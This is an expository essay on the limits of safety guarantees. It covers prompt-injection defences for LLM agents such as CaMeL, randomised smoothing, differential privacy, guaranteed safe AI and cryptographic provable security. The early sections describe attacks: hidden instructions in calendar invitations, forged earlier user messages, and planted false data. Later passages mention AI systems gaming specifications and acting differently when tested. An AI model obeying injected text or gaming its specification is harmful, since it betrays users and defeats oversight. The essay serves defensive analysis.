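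Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, turn this advice into six specific patterns. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what more limited agents could do safely. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

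| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if it is in the user's request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything untrusted | Change the content that those actions handle |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Make the answer for that document wrong |
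| Dual model | One model uses tools but never sees untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the values that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it | Corrupt the values that pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the action chosen before the deletion |

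CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is the best-known example of the code-then-execute pattern. Suppose a user tells an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe.

1. The first model sees the user's request but none of the calendar. It writes a short program that reads today's entries, has them formatted and emails the result to John Doe's address.
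2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the entries.
3. A second model, which has no tools, turns the entries into readable text.
4. The software emails that text to the address in the program. The first model never reads it.

CaMeL's software also tracks where each value came from and checks this against rules before it acts. This matters when the address comes from untrusted text, for example if the user asks the assistant to write to whoever organised the next meeting.

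Suppose a stranger sends the user a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions to forward the whole inbox. Those instructions may completely control the second model's output, but that model can only return text. The program has no step that reads the inbox, and it already contains the address. The attack fails every time because the system sets the structure of the task before the hostile text arrives, much as a parameterised query does.

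The stranger can still change what the email says, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge. John Doe might receive a false schedule, or an urgent payment request that seems to come from the user. The design also doesn't protect against hostile text that the user unwittingly pastes into the original request.

The models in this example are as easy to confuse as before, but the system has a fix for one harm, sending the user's mail to someone the user did not choose. Anyone who claims to have solved prompt injection should therefore name the harm they have ruled out and the system it applies to.

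Filtering out hostile instructions is not enough. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, deceived agents by planting false data. They found flaws in several real products, including Claude in Chrome, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, that let attackers make a browser agent click where they chose or run their own code through a coding agent. The researchers concluded that current agents do not keep trusted data separate from untrusted data. CaMeL's record of sources is meant to provide that separation.

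The guarantee also depends on building the system properly. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted a CaMeL-style control to agents that operate a computer by typing commands into a shell. Across five models, each tested on 200 combinations of attack and task, the control did not clearly reduce attack success. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptation. One possible reason for the result is that a shell command can do almost anything, so a control that permits shell use rules out very little.

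### What the designs cost

*AgentSys* (2026) compared several defences on AgentDojo, a standard set of office-type tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 29.97% of the harmless tasks. Spotlighting, which adaptive attackers had already broken, completed 59.85%.

This is probably close to a worst case for CaMeL. The paper presented a rival defence and used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. CaMeL needs its first model to write a correct program without seeing the data, which a stronger model should do much better.

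Some loss of usefulness will remain no matter how good the model is. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that most could not support tasks in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. If a user asks an agent to read the builder's email and do whatever it requests, the agent cannot settle on a plan before reading the email. It could ask the user to approve each step, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired people approve unsafe actions.

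Parameterised queries have almost no drawbacks for a website, so it is easy to insist on them. The equivalent fix for agents removes some of the abilities people want agents to have. A sensible compromise might be to insist on a fix for a short list of serious harms, such as unauthorised payments and leaked company files, and to rely on the model's own resistance for the rest. A 99% defence is much more useful when the attacks that get through cannot cause those harms.

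### The argument that agents may always be vulnerable

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think the problem goes deeper than the mixing of instructions and data. In one of their examples, an agent receives an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The request is normal, and its legitimacy depends on whether the approval is real. A design that ignores everything in the email will block genuine refunds along with fraudulent ones.

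Their proof is short:

1. Imagine two situations. In the first, the approval is genuine and the agent should pay. In the second, an attacker has invented it and the agent should refuse.
2. Suppose that the agent has made every check available to it, and that everything it can observe is the same in both situations.
3. The agent must then pay with the same probability in both. Call this probability q.
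4. The fraud succeeds with probability q, and the agent wrongly refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − q.

When an agent can't tell forged requests from genuine ones, the rate at which it obeys forgeries and the rate at which it refuses genuine requests always add up to one. An agent that resists 99% of these forgeries must also refuse 99% of the genuine requests that look the same.

The proof is valid, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge it does not show that one always will. If the agent can look up the approval in the finance department's records, the two situations no longer look the same to it. The attacker then has to break into those records, which is an ordinary security problem.

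Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each method of checking covers only some of them. This objection seems less damaging than it sounds, because in many systems only a few actions could do serious harm, and a designer can require a check before each of them whatever context the attacker invents. Some genuine requests will be delayed by a check or fail it, so the trade-off remains, but it is much smaller.

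The proof is not specific to language models. A human assistant who received the same email and had no way to check it would face the same choice. In that respect, the proof supports OpenAI's comparison with scams. It would also hold for a new kind of model that kept instructions and data perfectly separate, whereas David C's argument would not.

The experiments support the claim of impossibility less than they seem to. They show another defence that appeared to stop more than 99% of attacks until an attacker adapted to it. The emails that worked on Gemini 3 Pro came from a test in which the user had authorised an email assistant only to read. An automated attacker, which had seen the assistant's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tried to make the assistant send a reply. The attacker had up to 45 attempts in each of 150 scenarios and succeeded in 96.7% of them, compared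 with 0.67% for unoptimised emails.

But the system already had enough information to refuse, because the user had not authorised it to send anything. The attacker's most common strategy was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the assistant treated as real. An assistant built on the plan-then-execute pattern would have had no sending step in its plan, so every one of these attacks would have failed.

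Much the same is true of a test with no attacker. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave assistants an email thread that combined a permitted task with an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Telling the assistants that outside messages needed approval reduced the failure rate to zero for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet, and to 12% for GPT-5.2. A rule in the email software could have blocked unapproved outside messages from all three.

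The proof applies fully when a user wants an agent to act on a stranger's word and the agent has nothing to check it against. Somebody then has to decide how many genuine requests to refuse in order to stop the forged ones, however good the model is.

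## Proof as the standard and the assumptions behind a guarantee

Proofs of safety hold only under certain conditions, and so does Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof of a limit. AI researchers offer guarantees about the effect of small changes to an image and the influence of one person's data. The most ambitious guarantees are about what an AI system does to the world.

### Randomised smoothing

An attacker can often alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier gives it the wrong label. Researchers proposed many defences in the 2010s, and stronger attacks defeated most of them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee that holds against every attack of a limited size, including attacks nobody has thought of. The method, randomised smoothing, has four steps:

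1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on the copies and count its answers.
3. Return the most common answer.
4. Use the counts to calculate how far anyone could change the original image without changing that answer.

Let p_A be the probability that the classifier gives the top answer for a noisy copy, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The result cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than

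R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

Suppose σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R is about 0.64. An attacker could stay within that limit by changing one pixel by about 163 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or 100 pixels by about 16 each. A typical test photograph has about 50,000 pixels.

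The formula works because altering the image shifts all of its noisy copies together. Even if all of the classifier's wrong answers lie in the direction of the shift, an alteration of 0.3 cannot reduce the top answer's share from 90% to less than about 75%. In this worst case, it takes an alteration of 0.64 to reduce the share to 50%, where another answer could win. The argument assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to networks too large to analyse directly.

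Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per photograph from ImageNet, a standard image collection. They accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. The table gives their results.

| Guaranteed radius | Correct label, with certificate | Correct label, without requiring a certificate |
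|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius, but it also makes the classifier worse at recognising ordinary photographs.

The certificate guarantees that the classifier's answer will stay the same under small changes to the image, even if that answer is wrong. If the classifier mistakes a bus for a lorry in most of the noisy copies, the certified answer is "lorry". The guarantee also does not cover larger alterations that would not fool a person, such as a rotated photograph or a big sticker on a road sign.

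Researchers later extended the idea beyond images. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalizes the guarantee to other kinds of noise and applies it to attackers who tamper with training labels. But these certificates still hold only if the attacker's changes stay within a limit. That is a reasonable assumption about someone who retouches a photograph or alters a few labels, but a poor one for prompt injection, where the attacker may write the whole email. This kind of certificate is therefore of little use for the agents in the last section.

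### Differential privacy

Cohen and colleagues explain that an earlier proof about smoothing borrowed its inequalities from differential privacy, a way to limit how much one person's data can affect a published result. Statisticians use differential privacy for surveys and censuses, and AI developers can use it in training by capping each example's influence and adding noise.

Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it that takes a dataset and produces an output. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ only in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

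Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ.

An old survey technique meets this definition. Each person asked about drug use tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user says yes with probability 3/4 and anyone else with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero. A single yes is weak evidence about the person who gave it, but researchers can still estimate how common drug use is from the share of yes answers. If half of the respondents say yes, about half of all respondents use drugs.

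The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person is in a dataset, and then sees the published result. The table shows the highest probability the observer could then assign to the person being in it when δ is zero.

| ε | e^ε | Greatest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
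| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

A guarantee with an ε of 10 therefore permits almost complete disclosure. The system may leak much less in practice, since ε only sets an upper limit, but the evidence for that comes from tests of the system, and the proof adds very little. Small values can also add up. By the simplest calculation, ten results from the same data, each with an ε of 1, have a combined ε of 10.

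δ can hide a serious failure too. A procedure that picks one person at random from a million and publishes their entire record satisfies the definition with ε at zero and δ at one in a million. It exposes somebody every time it runs, so δ needs to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. A developer might train a language model so that no single document has much influence, but a phone number that appears in 50 documents gets much weaker protection. Even a tiny ε does not prevent every harm that comes from data. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can raise a smoker's premium whether or not that smoker took part. The guarantee of differential privacy still holds, because taking part made little difference, but the smoker may have wanted protection from the higher premium.

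### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees about an AI system's effects on its surroundings. Their framework has three parts:

- World model: a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
- Safety specification: a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- Verifier: a method that shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

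Suppose an AI system controls the cooling in a vaccine store. The world model describes how the indoor temperature responds to the cooling at outdoor temperatures between −10°C and 40°C. The specification requires the vaccines to stay between 2°C and 8°C. The AI proposes a schedule for the next hour, and the verifier checks it against every outdoor temperature in the range. If the schedule fails, an ordinary thermostat takes over. Nobody needs to understand how the AI came up with the schedule, which is a big advantage when the AI is a neural network.

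Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful systems, because testers may miss a serious failure and an AI might behave differently when it detects a test. They cite the history of bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s, before better engineering theory cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for theory, though the theory achieved a low failure rate rather than a proof that bridges stand.

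The framework allows weaker versions of each part. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and level 9 requires a sound upper limit, possibly zero, on the probability of failure. They grade specifications from 0 to 7. Hand-written rules for limited properties, like the temperature rule, are level 3. A level 7 specification would contain everything humans might want in every context, and nobody knows how to write one.

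The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, funds research of this kind through a programme called Safeguarded AI. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA (2025) described abandoning the selection process for the programme's second technical area and widening the first, which had focused on controlling physical systems, to include verifying software and hardware. ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists the second area as cancelled. The revised plan, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, proposes an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* dates the revision to May 2026, attributes it to the rapid progress of frontier AI, and says the programme will apply the tools to cybersecurity.

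This seems a sensible choice because software is much easier to describe exactly than most of the physical world. ARIA still hopes that AI will eventually work safely in areas that now need human supervision.

### The gap between the proof and the world

The vaccines could spoil even if the proof were flawless. The world model might be inaccurate because it omits the possibility that someone leaves the door open on a hot day. Or the specification might not match what people wanted. If it refers to the thermometer's reading, the AI could satisfy it by cooling the thermometer and letting the vaccines get warm.

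Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the second problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They accept that a specification may have to be very accurate if the AI is good at planning. They also mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the hardware. For example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in the next row, and proofs about software normally assume this cannot happen.

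Andrew Dickson's critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, focuses on these gaps. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, quotes and answers it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Dickson argues that proofs cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. For example, engineers verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander but proved nothing about the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson concludes that people should not expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines, drones with strong guarantees that they will never hurt anyone, or chatbots proven never to misinform.

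Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that an inexact model can still be safe to rely on if its errors are on the cautious side. The model of the vaccine store could allow for the door being open at any time and for any length of time. If a schedule passes under all those conditions, nobody has to predict when the staff will open the door. Ammann calls this a sound overapproximation. It makes the verifier reject some schedules that would have been fine, and somebody still has to think of including the door in the model.

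Ammann's second line of defence is to monitor the system while it runs. If the temperature departs from the model's predictions, a simpler controller takes over. This should work well for a store that warms up slowly, even if nobody thought of the door. It is less useful if the harm happens quickly or no sensor measures it.

The proponents also deny promising perfection. Martinez Suñe, replying to Dickson, points out that the specification can itself include probabilities of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation. If the world model is wrong with probability at most r at each step, a plan that someone has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

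(1 − r)^n

If the failure rate per step, r, is 0.1%, the guaranteed probability that a 1,000-step plan is safe is only about 37%. Raising that to 99% requires an r of about 0.001%. This is one reason to verify short plans and check again often. No proof can supply r, which has to be measured by comparing the model with the world, so a guarantee about a physical system always depends partly on measurement.

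The dispute over DNA is partly about what the specification says. Dalrymple and colleagues list synthesis machines that provably cannot make "certain pathogens" among the easier early projects. That is plausible if the machine checks every order against a list of those pathogens. Dickson doubts that anyone can prove a machine will never make harmful DNA, which is a broader specification because no list can cover everything harmful.

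Ammann suggests going beyond lists by modeling how each protein in a virus interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting any virus that might enter those cells. Ammann admits this would also block some useful gene therapies. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said biological guarantees would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Even if Ammann's check worked perfectly, a virus that destroyed the world's wheat would pass it, because the specification covers only human cells.

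Ammann recommends the approach for things like power grids and supply chains but thinks natural language is too open-ended for it to suit chatbots. Ammann also wants to use it on AI systems capable of exploiting human psychology, though, and a commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of that. The post's partial answer is to restrict what the AI can say. If the AI must prove that its solution is correct and the only correct one, it can either give that solution or decline, so it has almost no room to manipulate anyone. But few of the questions people ask an AI have a single provable answer.

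Dickson is probably right about most of the harms people fear from advanced AI, because those harms involve human beings or biology that nobody can model well. The replies are more convincing for equipment whose behaviour engineers already understand.

### What cheap proofs change

Verification also used to require too much work. Ammann cites seL4, an operating system kernel, as an example of fully verified software, but says that such verification took a great deal of labour.

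AI now does some of that work. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step, so nobody has to trust the author. Even if an AI makes thousands of mistakes or tries to cheat, the kernel should accept only a valid proof.

*Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the software company Galois, found when Claude Code was new that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but needed a human to manage the project. In August 2026, Anthropic set Claude to work on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude worked largely on its own, and the finished proof uses 29,511 smaller theorems, all of which the team had rechecked.

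The cost of proofs about programs has not fallen as quickly. Leo Yao (2026) writes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a master's thesis from May, that verified code is still too expensive to be common in production. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant, reported in June that an important step, turning a program and its specification into a list of statements to prove, had not scaled. But if costs keep falling, developers could verify a lot of ordinary software, rather than only a few critical parts as they have until now.

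Making proofs easier to produce does not make it easier to decide what to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and mathematicians agree on what it means, but software requirements are much easier to get wrong. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list, and specifies only that no item in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that deletes the whole list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items out of order, and the proof checker would accept the proof. The specification also needed to say that the output contains the same items as the input.

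If an AI writes the specification as well as the program and the proof, it may choose a specification that is easy to satisfy, so somebody has to read the specification carefully. When proofs are easy to produce, there are many more specifications to read.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but thought modelling and specification were harder, and the evidence so far fits this. Ammann thinks AI can help with specifications too, for instance by finding surprising cases that a draft allows. That should work for the sorting program, because anyone who saw the empty list would know something was wrong. It will be harder for a word like "harm", because people disagree about which cases count as harm.

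Hatfield-Dodds welcomes formally verified software but does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety. This is fair. Software without bugs would give a hostile AI fewer ways to break into computers, but the AI could still deceive their users.

### Whether impossibility results rule out a guarantee

Some papers claim that no amount of cheap proof can help, because guarantees of AI safety are mathematically impossible. Jasper Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes several such claims. One is that checking whether an AI is safe is coNP-complete, which puts it among a family of problems that computer scientists believe no fast method can always solve. The argument goes as follows:

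1. Take any logical formula with m variables, each of which is true or false.
2. Build an AI that takes values for the variables as its input. It acts safely if they make the formula true and unsafely if they make it false.
3. This AI is always safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m possible inputs.
4. A fast method for checking any AI would therefore be a fast method for deciding whether any formula is always true.

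The argument is valid, but it applies to methods that have to work for every possible AI and doesn't rule out verifying a particular one. An AI that can only choose between two harmless actions is easy to verify, however complicated its reasoning. CaMeL similarly gets its guarantee from the ordinary software around its models.

Yao says that the result also covers systems with a small permitted error rate, and that powerful AI would need a rate below one in a billion. But the proof works only if the permitted rate is below 1/2^m, where m is the number of bits in the input. At a rate of one in a billion, the proof applies only to systems with inputs of 29 bits or fewer. Such a system has at most 537 million possible inputs, and a computer could test them all.

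Yao also claims that safe systems have "measure zero", meaning that someone who chose an AI's parameters at random would have no chance of getting a safe one. The proof contradicts itself. Yao assumes that the margin of safety changes continuously with the parameters, then claims that an arbitrarily small change can make any safe system unsafe. But if a system has some margin to spare, a small enough change must leave it safe. In Yao's own experiment, about 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold.

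Yao also proves that for any finite set of tests, some dangerous system will pass them all, which is, if anything, a reason to want proofs.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, draws on Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails. The proof concerns the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". For a large enough n, the statement is true of some prompts, but no checker can prove it of any of them. If one could, a program shorter than n could search through all possible proofs until it found a proof of the statement for some prompt, then print that prompt, which would contradict the statement.

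The unprovable fact is about how much a prompt's text can be compressed, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would stop it. In fact, Vassilev takes the prompts from the set that the guardrails already block. A filter that refuses every prompt is useless, but it is trivial to prove that it lets no harmful ones through, which refutes the claim that every filter must fail.

Vassilev also offers a version of the theorem for real systems, which limit prompt length. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove this false statement as confirming the theorem, but the theorem was supposed to give a true statement that the checker cannot prove. Vassilev's practical advice, to keep looking for new attacks and update the guardrails, is sound and doesn't depend on the theorem.

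Panigrahy and Sharan's *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* proves that, under its strict definitions, a system that is both accurate and trusted cannot also match or exceed human ability in every case. An accurate system never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and a trusted system is one that people assume to be accurate. The result still allows for a guarantee if people accept a system that sometimes declines to answer a question a human could have solved.

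A particular system may be possible to verify even though no method can verify every system. For example, no method can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop, but a program that counts to ten clearly will. These impossibility results are more worrying for a developer who trains a huge neural network and only afterwards looks for a proof that it is safe, because nothing in the training made such a proof likely to exist. Developers who want a guarantee will probably have to plan for it from the start, by confining the network with software simple enough to verify.

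## Cryptography and security stated as the cost of an attack

Most of the theorems cryptographers prove about their systems are about how much work an attack would take, and few rule out every attack. Cryptographers have an exact way to state that amount of work, but over the years they have repeatedly found that their estimates were too high.

### A cipher nobody can break

Suppose a manager wants to send a colleague the word HIRE in secret. They have already agreed in person on four random numbers between 0 and 25: 3, 19, 8 and 22. The manager moves each letter forward in the alphabet by the corresponding number, returning to A after Z, and sends KBZA. The colleague moves each letter back by the same number to recover HIRE.

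An eavesdropper who tries every set of four numbers will find HIRE, along with every other four-letter word. For example, 5, 19, 8 and 22 would turn FIRE into KBZA. All the sets are equally likely, so the eavesdropper learns nothing from KBZA about which word the manager sent, however powerful their computer is.

This cipher is the one-time pad. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof that it has perfect secrecy, which means that for every message m and every ciphertext c (the scrambled text),

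Pr[message = m | ciphertext = c] = Pr[message = m]

With a one-time pad, seeing the ciphertext does not change how likely any message is. The pad is therefore a fix, provided its numbers are random, secret and used only once. Soviet agencies reused some of their pads in the 1940s, and American codebreakers read some of the messages.

Perfect secrecy requires a key as long as everything the two people will ever send. To encrypt a terabyte of backups this way, a company would first need to deliver a terabyte of random numbers in secret. Shannon proved that no perfectly secret cipher can avoid this. If there are fewer keys than possible messages, an eavesdropper can try every key, list the results and rule out every message not on the list.

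Perfect secrecy also doesn't stop tampering. A rival who guesses that the message is HIRE can change the encrypted K to an I in transit, and the colleague will read FIRE.

### Security as an amount of work

Everyday encryption uses short keys, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could break it. Cryptographers therefore define security against attackers with limited computing power. In concrete security, a system is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker running for at most time t has an advantage greater than ε.

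Advantage measures how much better the attacker does than someone guessing. In one standard test, the attacker chooses two messages, the defender tosses a coin and encrypts one of them, and the attacker has to tell which it was. Then

advantage = 2 × Pr[correct answer] − 1

An attacker who guesses at random is right half the time and has an advantage of zero, while one who is right 50.5% of the time has an advantage of 1%.

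Cryptographers often summarise t and ε in one number. A system has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^n steps, or more precisely if t divided by ε is at least 2^n for every known attack. AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, can use a 128-bit key, which has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Suppose an attacker can test 10^18 keys a second:

1. Testing them all takes 3.4 × 10^38 ÷ 10^18 = 3.4 × 10^20 seconds.
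2. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so the search takes about 10^13 years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe.

An attacker who gave up after a year would have about a one in ten trillion chance of having found the key.

The length of a key can overstate its security. Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers set up a secret key over the internet, relies on mathematical problems that can be solved faster than by guessing. RSA, which depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number, needs a key of about 3,072 bits to reach 128 bits of security. P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve system, has 256-bit keys, but the best published attack takes only about 2^128 steps.

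The definition of concrete security covers every possible attacker, including those with undiscovered methods, but the numbers come from the best published attacks. Nobody has proved that breaking AES takes anything like 2^128 steps. People believe it does because skilled researchers have spent decades looking for a faster attack and have barely improved on that figure. "128 bits" is therefore a well-tested estimate that a new attack could lower.

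### What a reduction proves

Cryptographers can at least reduce the number of things they have to estimate. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that for many public-key systems, an efficient attack would give an efficient way to solve a particular mathematical problem. Cryptographers call a proof of this a reduction. How hard that problem is remains an open question.

Michael Rabin's scheme from 1979 is a simple example. The public key is a number N, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it, divides by N and sends the remainder. Suppose somebody has a program that breaks the scheme by finding a number whose square leaves a given remainder. The same program can find the secret primes. With N = 77, it works like this:

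1. Pick a number, say 10. Its square is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23.
2. Give 23 to the program. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The program has no way to tell which one was picked.
3. If the answer is 32, subtract 10 to get 22. The largest number that divides both 22 and 77 is 11, which is one of the primes. An answer of 45 leads to the other prime, 7.
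4. If the answer is 10 or 67, which happens half the time, start again with a new number.

Anyone who can break the scheme in time t can therefore factor N in about 2t on average. If factoring N is infeasible, then breaking the scheme is also infeasible.

The proof assumes that factoring is hard and that the attacker has only public information. If the attacker can also persuade the owner of the key to decrypt a few numbers, the owner's answers can replace the program's output, and the steps above reveal the secret primes. A proof of security under one threat model can therefore describe an attack that works under another.

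### The dispute over provable security

Neal Koblitz, one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes first circulated *Another Look at "Provable Security"* in 2004. The paper criticised how cryptographers use such proofs. They thought the phrase "proof of security" promised too much and suggested "reductionist security argument" instead.

The reduction for Rabin's scheme loses only a factor of two, but others lose far more. Suppose a reduction for a signature scheme must guess which of 2^40 messages an attacker will forge a signature for. Its chance of solving the hard problem is then 2^40 times smaller than the attacker's chance of success. If the problem has 128 bits of security, the theorem guarantees only 88 bits for the scheme. The designer could make up the difference with a longer key, but Koblitz and Menezes complained that people often cited the theorem and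 kept the short one. In one example, they put recommended settings into a published bound and found that it guaranteed security only against attackers with a negative running time.

Proofs can also be wrong. OAEP, a common method of preparing messages for RSA, had a published proof for about six years before Victor Shoup found a gap in it. Other researchers then repaired the proof for RSA.

Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that the criticism rested on philosophical errors and spread misconceptions. Ivan Damgård was more conciliatory in 2007, arguing that theorists and practitioners both needed to think harder about what such results mean in practice.

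Koblitz and Menezes seem right about the numbers, because a bound too weak for the key in use guarantees nothing useful about that key. But reductions are still valuable because they let researchers concentrate on a few problems, such as factoring, instead of spending decades trying to break each new scheme. The OAEP episode supports both sides. The proof misled people for years, but Shoup could find the error only because the designers had made an exact claim.

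### How the field retired SHA-1

When the estimated cost of an attack falls, cryptographers try to replace the algorithm before anyone can afford the attack. One example is SHA-1, a hash function that turns a file of any size into a short, 160-bit fingerprint. People digitally sign the fingerprint instead of the whole file, so if an attacker can make two files with the same fingerprint (a collision), someone may sign the harmless one and the attacker can substitute the other. Finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2^80 steps.

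| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu published an attack that would take about 2^69 steps, roughly 2,000 times fewer |
| 2006 | NIST told US agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures as soon as practical, and by the end of 2010 |
| 2011 | NIST let agencies keep making SHA-1 signatures until the end of 2013, at their own risk |
| January 2017 | Chrome and Firefox began rejecting website certificates signed with SHA-1 |
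| February 2017 | Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, produced the first collision, in about 2^63 steps |
| 2022 | NIST told agencies to remove SHA-1 completely by the end of 2030 |

NIST acted 11 years before anyone produced a SHA-1 collision. PHP's developers, by contrast, left a known bug in place partly because nobody had shown how to exploit it. In 2012 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier published an estimate by Jesse Walker that a SHA-1 collision would cost about $2.8 million that year and $173,000 by 2018. This estimate is a good use of the attack-cost standard because it gives a sum of money, a date and a reason to expect the sum to fall.

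The process was still slow. NIST pushed back its deadline by three years, and the browsers finished only weeks before the collision. Some uses of SHA-1 remained safe after signatures became unsafe, because nobody has published a practical way to find a file that matches a fingerprint somebody else has chosen.

Governments are now retiring RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography in the same way, because a large quantum computer could break both, though no such machine exists yet. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030.

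### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a well-known assumption about how hard some problems are. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed OpenAI's result in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

A 3-SAT problem is to find values for variables that meet every condition in a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that solving the hardest cases with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c greater than zero. The new algorithms take 2^o(n) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than n.

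Even a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT could be slower at finding an AES key than trying every key. The search for the key can be written as a 3-SAT problem, but the formula needs many extra variables to describe the inner workings of the cipher. Suppose, with invented figures, that the formula has n = 10,000 variables and the algorithm takes 2^(n/log₂ n) steps. The attack would then take about 2^750 steps, while trying every 128-bit key would take only 2^128.

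The refutation does more damage to theory. Researchers had proved many theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this other problem is hard". Those theorems are still correct, but they no longer give any reason to think the other problems are hard. A security proof that assumes factoring is hard would lose its value in the same way if somebody found a fast method of factoring.

So far there has been one direct effect on cryptography. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, mentions that the refutation led to slightly faster-than-exponential attacks on structured lattices. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and structured ones underlie ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the main American standards for resisting quantum computers. But the improvement is asymptotic, meaning that it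 describes how the computation needed for an attack grows as the problem gets larger, not how much is needed to break any particular key.

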